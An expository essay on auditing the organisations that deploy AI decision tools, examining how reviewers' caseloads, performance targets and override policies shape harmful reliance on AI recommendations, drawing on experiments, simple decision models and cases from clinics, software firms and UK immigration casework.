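# Auditing deployer incentives and staffing rather than the AI model

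## When does relying on AI become harmful, and why look beyond the model?

Many organisations now let an AI system recommend a decision and have an employee approve it. Insurers do this for claims, banks for loans and employers for job applications. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions, and the reviewer is the deployer's employee who sees the output and makes or approves the decision. Reviewers rely on the AI when they accept its output as the decision, or as a main ground for it, and override it when they decide otherwise. Lawmakers depend a good deal on reviewers. The EU's AI Act, for example, mandates human oversight of high-risk systems, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

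How much human review improves decisions depends partly on the deployer. Suppose two benefit offices license the same model, which recommends whether to grant or refuse each application and is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases. In the careful office, reviewers each handle fifteen files a day, open the documents and can freely overrule the model. They catch 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations but also overturn 20 right ones, so the office ends with 60 wrong decisions. In the rushed office, reviewers each handle two hundred files a day, and a supervisor wants a written explanation whenever they overrule the model. They catch 5 wrong recommendations and overturn 5 right ones, so the office ends with 100 wrong decisions, as many as the model would have made alone. These figures are illustrative, but testing the model itself would not reveal the difference between the offices, because both use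 the same one.

Some of what happens in the rushed office is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A 30% error rate after ten correct suggestions is unusual, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to a working clinic. The difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers is still relevant to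 an auditor, because the deployer chooses who reviews the AI's suggestions.

### Justified and harmful reliance

Harmful reliance means accepting a wrong AI output that a reviewer with adequate time, information and authority would have corrected. In the example, even the careful office let through 40 wrong recommendations, so those are failures of the model or of the decision to buy it. The rushed office let through 95, and the extra 55 are harmful reliance.

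Researchers more often speak of over-reliance, and they define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. That comparison is more useful for an audit, but the baseline should be a reviewer who has enough time to do the job. A reviewer with thirty seconds per file would also do badly without the AI, so an audit that used that reviewer's unaided answers as the baseline might find almost no over-reliance in an understaffed office and would miss the understaffing.

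Agreement with the AI is also weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a reviewer who agrees may have reached the same answer independently. Experimenters address this by recording each person's answer before showing the advice, then counting how often people change their answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this design with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its cited sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 of their own errors and changing 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician had been wrong and the AI right, physicians switched in 64.3% of cases, which is justified reliance.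 When the physician had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6% of cases. Physicians who judged that at least one citation supported the wrong AI answer gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These groups are small and defined by the physicians' own impressions of support, so the difference is only an association. The study does establish that a tool can raise accuracy overall while leading competent people into errors they would not have made alone. The researchers could establish this only because they had the unaided answers, which a deployer does not have if its software shows the recommendation as soon as the file opens.

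Deference is often the right policy. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct) and *f* the share of right outputs that reviewers mistakenly overturn. The error rate of the final decisions is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and the reviewers improve on the model only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. When it is wrong 2% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely.

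The careful office has a ratio of 27. Suppose the provider releases a better model, wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, and the reviewers carry on as before. The careful office catches 12 of the 20 errors but overturns about 22 correct recommendations, so it ends with about 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if it had accepted every recommendation. The rushed office, which hardly ever intervenes, ends with about 24. More overrides can therefore mean more errors, and an auditor who simply rewarded disagreement would make matters worse. But the rushed office still accepts about eleven wrong recommendations that careful reviewers would have caught, and those applicants have lost a protection that the deployer presumably told them they had. Harmful reliance and total error are separate quantities, so an auditor needs at least a rough estimate of both.

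### People with AI against either alone

The arithmetic doesn't show how people actually perform. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Overall, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

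The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments in the pool used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the formula above because skill would raise *d* and lower *f*.

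Most of those experiments predate the systems that deployers now use. The same researchers have since automated the meta-analysis for generative AI. In its run of 26 October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes that also had the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35. The same pattern thus appears with generative AI. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular claims department. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work between them, but the researchers treat that finding as exploratory.

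Studies of recent models in medicine have found similar results. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians real consultation questions under three conditions: no AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their management plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. The transcripts show that they lost points by relying on the AI too little, leaving out many appropriate actions it had raised. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three earlier randomised trials and also reports that physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

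There is still a case for auditing deployers, although this evidence rules out the simple argument that more human intervention is always safer. According to the same physicians' study, the remaining errors become harder to notice as models improve, while workload and time pressure make reviewers less able to catch them. In the terms above, *e* falls and *d* may fall with it. The errors that reviewers miss then reach patients or applicants with a human's approval.

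There is also direct evidence that a deployer can change reliance without changing the model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then introduced coaching and peer champions, and showed each clinician their own rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate then fell substantially. Over the whole study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians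 who did not know which group a visit belonged to.

The clinics also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the improvement cannot all be credited to management. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Even so, ranking staff by how often they leave an alert unresolved sets a performance target that rewards acting on the AI's advice. Penda had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. With a worse model, or one that had drifted, the same ranking would have pushed clinicians towards harmful reliance, and nothing in the ranking would have shown the difference.

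### What a model audit leaves out

A model audit examines the AI system's accuracy, bias or documentation. The auditor typically runs the system on cases with known answers, compares error rates between groups of people and checks how stable the output is when irrelevant details change. In the notation above, the auditor estimates *e*. The other two quantities, *d* and *f*, describe the deployer's staff and their working conditions, so testing the software cannot measure them.

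Good model audits include this caveat. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, states that its experiments do not examine how recruiters use the assessments. It also argues that a verdict holds only for the configuration tested, since a new prompt, interface or set of permissions can change the system's behaviour. The configuration should include staffing, because a deployer that doubles its caseloads a month after passing an audit has changed the decision process at least as much as one that edits a prompt.

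A deployer audit examines how the organisation using the AI staffs, pays, instructs and monitors its reviewers. The idea has a place in existing taxonomies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes functional audits, which test whether a system still performs as intended after release, from audits of human interaction, which examine how users understand, trust and respond to recommendations. But studying how users respond is different from studying what their employer rewards, and an auditor could interview reviewers at length about trust without asking for the bonus plan.

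Aviation has had the same gap for decades. Elish (2019) observes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that regulators certify an autopilot as software, although in flight it works as a combination of software, hardware and pilot. No certificate covers how the three interact. If the autopilot hands over control as certified and the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

### Oversight on paper, blame in practice

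Elish calls the pilot's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, failed to recover from a stall. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that type of aircraft but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

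The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is closer to the office example. The operators made serious mistakes, and headlines blamed human error, but the control room also had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Management had known for weeks about the pipe that clogged and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Reading the maintenance instructions before the accident would have revealed this practice, which a test of the reactor's safety systems could not.

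Elish discusses public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also shows that a reviewer will not always take the blame, citing the Therac-25 radiation machine, where investigators traced massive overdoses to the manufacturer's software. The risk of being blamed seems greatest where the reviewer has formal authority, as pilots do under American rules, but little practical control.

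Rules that require a human reviewer can create this combination. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely. Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. They defer to wrong advice, and when they override advice, they often make the decision worse. American judges, for instance, frequently override risk scores that favour release and detain the defendant instead.

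His second objection follows from the first. If reviewers do not catch the errors, a rule requiring human review lets an agency adopt a system that it would not trust on its own, and nobody has to fix the system. Green's best illustration is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. But the score is useful only if it can alter decisions, in which case it needs to be accurate. The rule also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all faulted the investigators, although the chief himself put the system's error rate at 96%.

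A large experiment by European Commission researchers supports the empirical half of this argument. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from a model that used both, along with a warning from the researchers that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The second group was just as likely to follow the advice as the first. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 people were interviewed, so this finding is only a lead, but it suggests investigating the employer rather than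 individual psychology.

The case for deployer audits depends heavily on how far Green's pessimism extends. If people cannot oversee algorithms under any conditions, then even a properly resourced reviewer would miss the errors, harmful reliance in the strict sense hardly exists, and the remedy is to repair or withdraw the system. But Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, criticises the literature for treating oversight as generic when its effects depend on how an organisation arranges the work. That seems right, so working conditions are worth examining before anyone concludes that reviewers are useless.

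Green proposes an institutional remedy: before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and win public approval. Caseloads and bonuses can change soon after adoption, so someone would still have to examine the deployer once the system is running.

Three kinds of record can show the conditions under which reviewers work. Performance targets are the figures a deployer uses to judge, pay or discipline its staff and managers, such as cases closed per hour or the rate of agreement with the AI. Caseloads are the number of cases each reviewer must handle in a given time, and they appear in rosters and work queues. Override policies set out when a reviewer may depart from a recommendation, who must approve it and how much explanation the reviewer must give. Most deployers will have some records of each kind,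 and an auditor can read them without access to the model's code.

However, none of these records shows that any decision was wrong. Two hundred files a day may be a comfortable load if most are changes of address, and a target for agreement with the AI may do little damage if the AI is nearly always right. The question is whether regulators and auditors can still detect harmful reliance by examining targets, caseloads and override policies, and what else they would have to measure to show that a deployer's working conditions had caused wrong decisions.

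## Do performance targets and caseloads change how people use AI advice?

Auditing a deployer's incentives and staffing is worthwhile only if they change how reviewers use AI advice. They plausibly do, but the effects may be small, and experiments that varied time, pay and accountability have had mixed results.

### A model of the reviewer's choice

A simple model helps to separate the ways in which an employer can influence a reviewer. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A reviewer sees a recommendation and either accepts it at once or checks the case closely. Let *e* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the AI is wrong (the previous section used *e* for the true error rate, which may be quite different). Let *B* be the reward for catching an error, *K* the personal cost of departing from the AI and *T* the cost of the time that a close check takes. Assume that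 a close check always finds the error if there is one. Checking then pays when

*e* × (*B* − *K*) > *T*

*B* includes any bonus or praise, and the reviewer's own wish to get the case right. Requiring written reasons for departing from the AI raises *K*, and so does a target for staying close to its figures, such as UnitedHealth's length-of-stay target. A heavier caseload raises *T*, because each minute spent on one file delays the others.

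Suppose *e* is 5%, *B* is 100, *K* is 20 and *T* is 3. A check is worth 4 to the reviewer, which is more than *T*, so the reviewer checks. If the employer raises *K* to 60, a check is worth only 2 and the reviewer stops. The reviewer also stops if the employer raises *T* to 5 instead. The AI is the same in all three cases. Real reviewers have different beliefs and handle different cases, so checking would probably decline gradually rather than stop all at once.

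Improving the AI can also lead reviewers to stop checking. If *e* falls to 2%, a check is worth 1.6, and *B* would have to exceed 170 to make checking worthwhile again. At 1%, it would have to exceed 320. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats this problem formally and proposes planting known errors among the cases, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models a payment for visible checking. This payment does not shrink as errors become rarer, but it could also encourage reviewers to open documents just so the log shows they did.

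The assumption that a close check always succeeds is generous. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, drop it. In their model, a person who works alone is right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub> and the AI is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub>. A correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β and working alone takes effort λ. Accepting the advice is then worth *P*<sub>AI</sub>(γ + β) − β, and working alone is worth *P*<sub>H</sub>(γ + β) − β − λ, so the person accepts whenever

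*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

With a reward of 6, a penalty of 4 and an effort cost of 1, the last term is 0.1. A reviewer who would be right 85% of the time alone will then accept advice from an AI they know to be right only 76% of the time. This reviewer has no bias or false beliefs, so training on automation bias would not help. Making the work easier or raising the stakes for the reviewer would help.

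### Time pressure and competing tasks

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure by asking online workers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance meant the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant copied. Some participants saw a countdown with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle, which they could exceed.

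In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for twenty minutes with or without the timers. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, over-reliance was 41% without the timers and 59% with them (p = 0.008). Time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. The average accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, while for people without any AI it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI was therefore more useful under pressure, even though participants copied more of its mistakes. A manager who tracked only speed and overall accuracy would have considered the timers a success.

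The first experiment had a less clear result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and over-reliance rose only from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed. If employees do the same, an auditor who arrives just after a deployer has cut its caseloads may still find hurried reviewing, and should ask for the earlier rosters. People who over-relied in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second, with or without timers, so a difference in over-reliance between two teams may reflect who works in them as well as how busy they are.

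Professionals also relied more on AI under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up a correct assessment for wrong advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. The experiment was small and such reversals were rare, so it is weak evidence that time pressure does not affect their frequency. The AI also improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure.

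Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found more reliance on AI under time pressure and another that found less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered first and then had a short time to revise their answer in light of the AI's. Cutting that time usually reduced reliance. The results probably differ because hurried people take whichever option is quickest, which may be keeping an answer they have already given or clicking "approve" on a recommendation. A large experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) fits this explanation. The 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. An auditor therefore needs to know which choices the software makes easy as well as how many cases each reviewer handles.

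Competing tasks may matter as much as time pressure. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simulated cockpit, who had to steer continuously while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students with it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet students with the aid did better over all 100 events than those without it.

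These students knew that the instruments were always right, and they thought that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. The model above would predict frequent checking, because *e* was high and a check meant looking at another part of the same screen. Steering took up much of their attention, so *T* may have been larger than it looks. But the result also suggests that people do not weigh each check as deliberately as the model assumes. Every student had the same workload, so the experiment does not show how much a lighter one would have helped.

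### Pay

Holstein and colleagues tested their model on 180 people who classified 30 distorted photographs with advice from an image-recognition system. Before each answer, participants chose whether to accept the advice or work alone. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, with or without the advice. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 if they had worked alone. A third group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 6 if they had worked alone on a photograph where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

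Participants accepted the advice about half the time in the baseline group and between 13% and 20% of the time in the groups with a bonus. The selective bonus improved how well person and AI performed together. The bonus that applied everywhere led participants to sacrifice right answers for the extra money. Reliance also fell on photographs where the AI was more accurate than the participants, so a payment that discourages harmful reliance can discourage justified reliance too. Likewise, a bonus for agreeing with the AI should increase both kinds of reliance, although the experiment did not include one.

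Paying for accuracy had much less effect in another study. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters with AI help were slightly less accurate with the bonus, and their over-reliance did not fall. By contrast, earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that higher pay for performance reduced over-reliance.

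Part of the conflict may arise because the bonus in Holstein's experiment rewarded a choice that anyone could make, to work alone, as long as the answer was then correct. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay raises quality only on tasks where more effort produces better work. If a reviewer lacks the documents or the training to recognise an error, raising *B* achieves little. An auditor should therefore not take an accuracy bonus in a deployer's pay policy as evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

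### Answering for one's decisions

Employers can also make reviewers answer for what they decide. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier experiments on accountability in people working with automation. In one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that accountable participants missed fewer events that the automation had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong directives. In both experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, which may have produced some of the effect. Wilkins tried to remove that influence in an experiment where 40 people played a simulation game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but Wilkins does not regard the result as conclusive.

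The reliability of the aid may matter too. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

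Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same approach on professional pilots, who flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of automation error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. It may have mattered more to students, who otherwise had nothing at stake.

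Professional tennis offers evidence from real work. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, confirm or overturn it in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' initial calls in 109 matches before this change and 589 after it. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both periods, so the researchers knew which calls were wrong.

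Once Hawk-Eye could overturn their calls, tennis umpires called more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points. The researchers attribute this shift to the different consequences of the two mistakes for the umpire. Overturning an "in" call usually settled the point, but an "out" call had already stopped the rally, so if it was overturned, the umpire had to decide in public whether to award the point or replay it. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not change significantly.

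The tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when the researchers restricted the comparison to events observed in both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But within a match, after Hawk-Eye had overturned one kind of call, umpires made fewer such calls on later close balls. Umpires decide before they see the machine's answer, so this is not a test of AI advice, but it is a reason to look at *K* separately for each kind of decision. If a claims reviewer faces no consequence for a wrong refusal but is reprimanded for a wrong payment, the mix of errors may shift against claimants while the total stays the same.

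A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Almog and colleagues cite Albright (2026), who found that lenient bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying information about risk was the same, as one would expect if judges feel safer when they can point to a recommendation. Concern for reputation can also discourage people from following advice. The same paper cites experiments in which people disregarded AI advice because of how following it might look to others. *K* may therefore be negative in a workplace where following the machine looks lazy, so an auditor cannot assume its sign without asking.

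### A company that doubled its output

Software development now provides the most detailed records of what happens when AI produces more than people can review. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

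The company reached the target in the tenth month. The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

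This looks like reviewers rationing their attention, as the model would predict when *T* rises. But the target, the new tools and the automated reviewers all arrived at about the same time, and the researchers present the review figures as a description of one company's trend. Late in the period the company also began to approve some changes automatically, which reflects management policy rather than reviewers' reliance. Reviewers may also have read some changes carefully and approved them without comment. And they did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

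Attention has declined similarly at other companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The share of changes that a human formally reviewed stayed at about 80% for those with no trace of AI use, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable use. Some developers leave no trace of their AI use, so the changes without traces probably include some made with AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

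### Would reversions reveal weaker review?

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers at the company undid after accepting them fell slightly. That share might have risen if reviewers had begun to miss more errors. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that the growing volume of changes dilutes the share of reversions, and that neither measure captures every defect or incident, or code that becomes harder to maintain.

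The number of reversions can also stay the same while reviewing gets worse, because it depends on how many errors the AI makes, how many reviewers miss, and how many of those somebody later notices and chooses to undo. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect and reviewers catch 60, so 40 reach customers. A year later, better tools produce only 50 defective changes per 1,000, but hurried reviewers catch just 10, so 40 still reach customers. If developers revert one in ten of these, there are four reversions per 1,000 changes in both years. But reviewers now catch 20% of defects instead of 60%, and at the earlier rate they would have caught another 20.

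Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. A rise in reversions would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but a flat rate is only weak reassurance. It is probably weaker still outside software. When a reviewer wrongly refuses a benefit, for example, nothing crashes, and the applicant may never learn of the mistake.

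### How far the findings apply to paid reviewers

Much of the experimental evidence comes from students and online workers, which may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. But expertise does not fully prevent the bias, which also affected the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

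Pay in these experiments is also unlike pay in most jobs. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how participants are paid in studies of AI-assisted decisions, found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned only a base payment and no bonus. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. An online worker on a flat fee earns the most per hour by accepting the advice and moving on. Such workers may behave like a reviewer whose employer counts only closed cases, but they are a poor guide to how a salaried professional with time to think would use the advice.

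There is moderately good causal evidence that people accept more wrong advice when time is short and accepting is the easiest thing to do. The size of the increase is uncertain because the clearest estimate comes from online workers solving puzzles. Pay can change reliance a great deal when it rewards the choice to work alone, but the results on paying for accuracy conflict. The evidence on accountability is thinner, and it shows an effect in students but not in pilots. None of these experiments gave employees a target for agreeing with an AI or kept them on a heavy caseload for months, so the conditions that most concern an auditor remain largely untested.

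An auditor who finds such conditions therefore has good reason to test whether reviewers are missing errors, but not to conclude that they are. Deployers could supply better evidence with little effort. When a deployer plans to raise caseloads or introduce a new target, it could make the change for some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, and compare how many known errors each group catches in the meantime.

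## How do the rules for overriding an AI recommendation affect decisions?

An override policy makes it harder for a reviewer to reject an AI recommendation than to accept it, whereas higher caseloads make every careful check harder. In the previous section's model, this added difficulty is a large part of *K*, the personal burden of departing from the AI. Some of the policy will be in a staff manual, but screen layout and supervisors' habits can matter just as much, so an auditor should watch someone reject a recommendation as well as read the rules for doing so.

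### What an override policy contains

Policies differ in who may override the AI's recommendation. If only senior staff can override it, a junior reviewer who suspects an error has to find a senior colleague and persuade them, while accepting the recommendation takes a click. Some deployers let any reviewer override the AI but require a supervisor's approval. Getting approval takes time and exposes the reviewer's judgement to the person who writes their appraisal. A policy may also allow changes in only one direction, such as letting staff raise a risk score but not lower it.

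If reviewers must explain rejections but not acceptances, each rejection takes a few extra minutes of typing, which matters little with fifteen files a day but a lot with two hundred. The software's records can also discourage rejections. If it stores a name and a reason for each rejection but only the time of each acceptance, a manager can later question individual rejections but has little to ask about the acceptances. The treatment of staff who often override the AI affects their colleagues too. Sending them for retraining teaches everyone else to let doubtful cases through, while asking what they have noticed about the model encourages others to challenge those cases.

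A small extension of the model puts these features together. Take a reviewer who has already looked at a case. Let *q* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong, and let *V* be the value the reviewer places on a right decision. *K* is the cost of overriding, as before, and *A* is the cost of accepting. Overriding is worth *qV* − *K* and accepting is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *A*, so the reviewer overrides when

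*q* > 1/2 + (*K* − *A*)/(2*V*)

If both answers cost the same, the reviewer overrides whenever the AI seems more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose, as an invented example, that *V* is 100 and accepting costs nothing. If overriding costs 20, the reviewer overrides only when at least 60% sure that the AI is wrong, and if it costs 60, only when at least 80% sure. If it costs more than 100, the reviewer accepts even recommendations that are certainly wrong. Only the difference between *K* and *A* matters at this stage, so a deployer can restore the balance by making rejection easier or acceptance harder.

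### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies a set of rules to the department's records and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The official either accepts the recommendation, meaning that the action is appropriate, or rejects it. Officials reportedly had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.

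In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group says that in some cases people may be so little involved that the decision legally counts as solely automated.

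The Home Office had already given the regulator a different account, in a dispute over a freedom of information request. It said that it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that an accepted action goes ahead only after an official enters it in a separate casework system, and that IPIC is not trained on data and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and that acceptance alone does not trigger an action.

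Both accounts could be true. A department can have no target for acceptances, sincerely encourage rejections and still make each rejection slower than an acceptance. The separate casework system may narrow the gap, since an official who accepts also has to type something. Only timing both routes would show whether it does. The Commissioner had no reason to time them, because the dispute was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents.

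The Home Office also described a yearly check of a random sample of data from a feature or business rule. This could well find a faulty rule, but it would be less likely to find an official who accepts every recommendation, unless someone also decides the sampled cases again without seeing the first answer.

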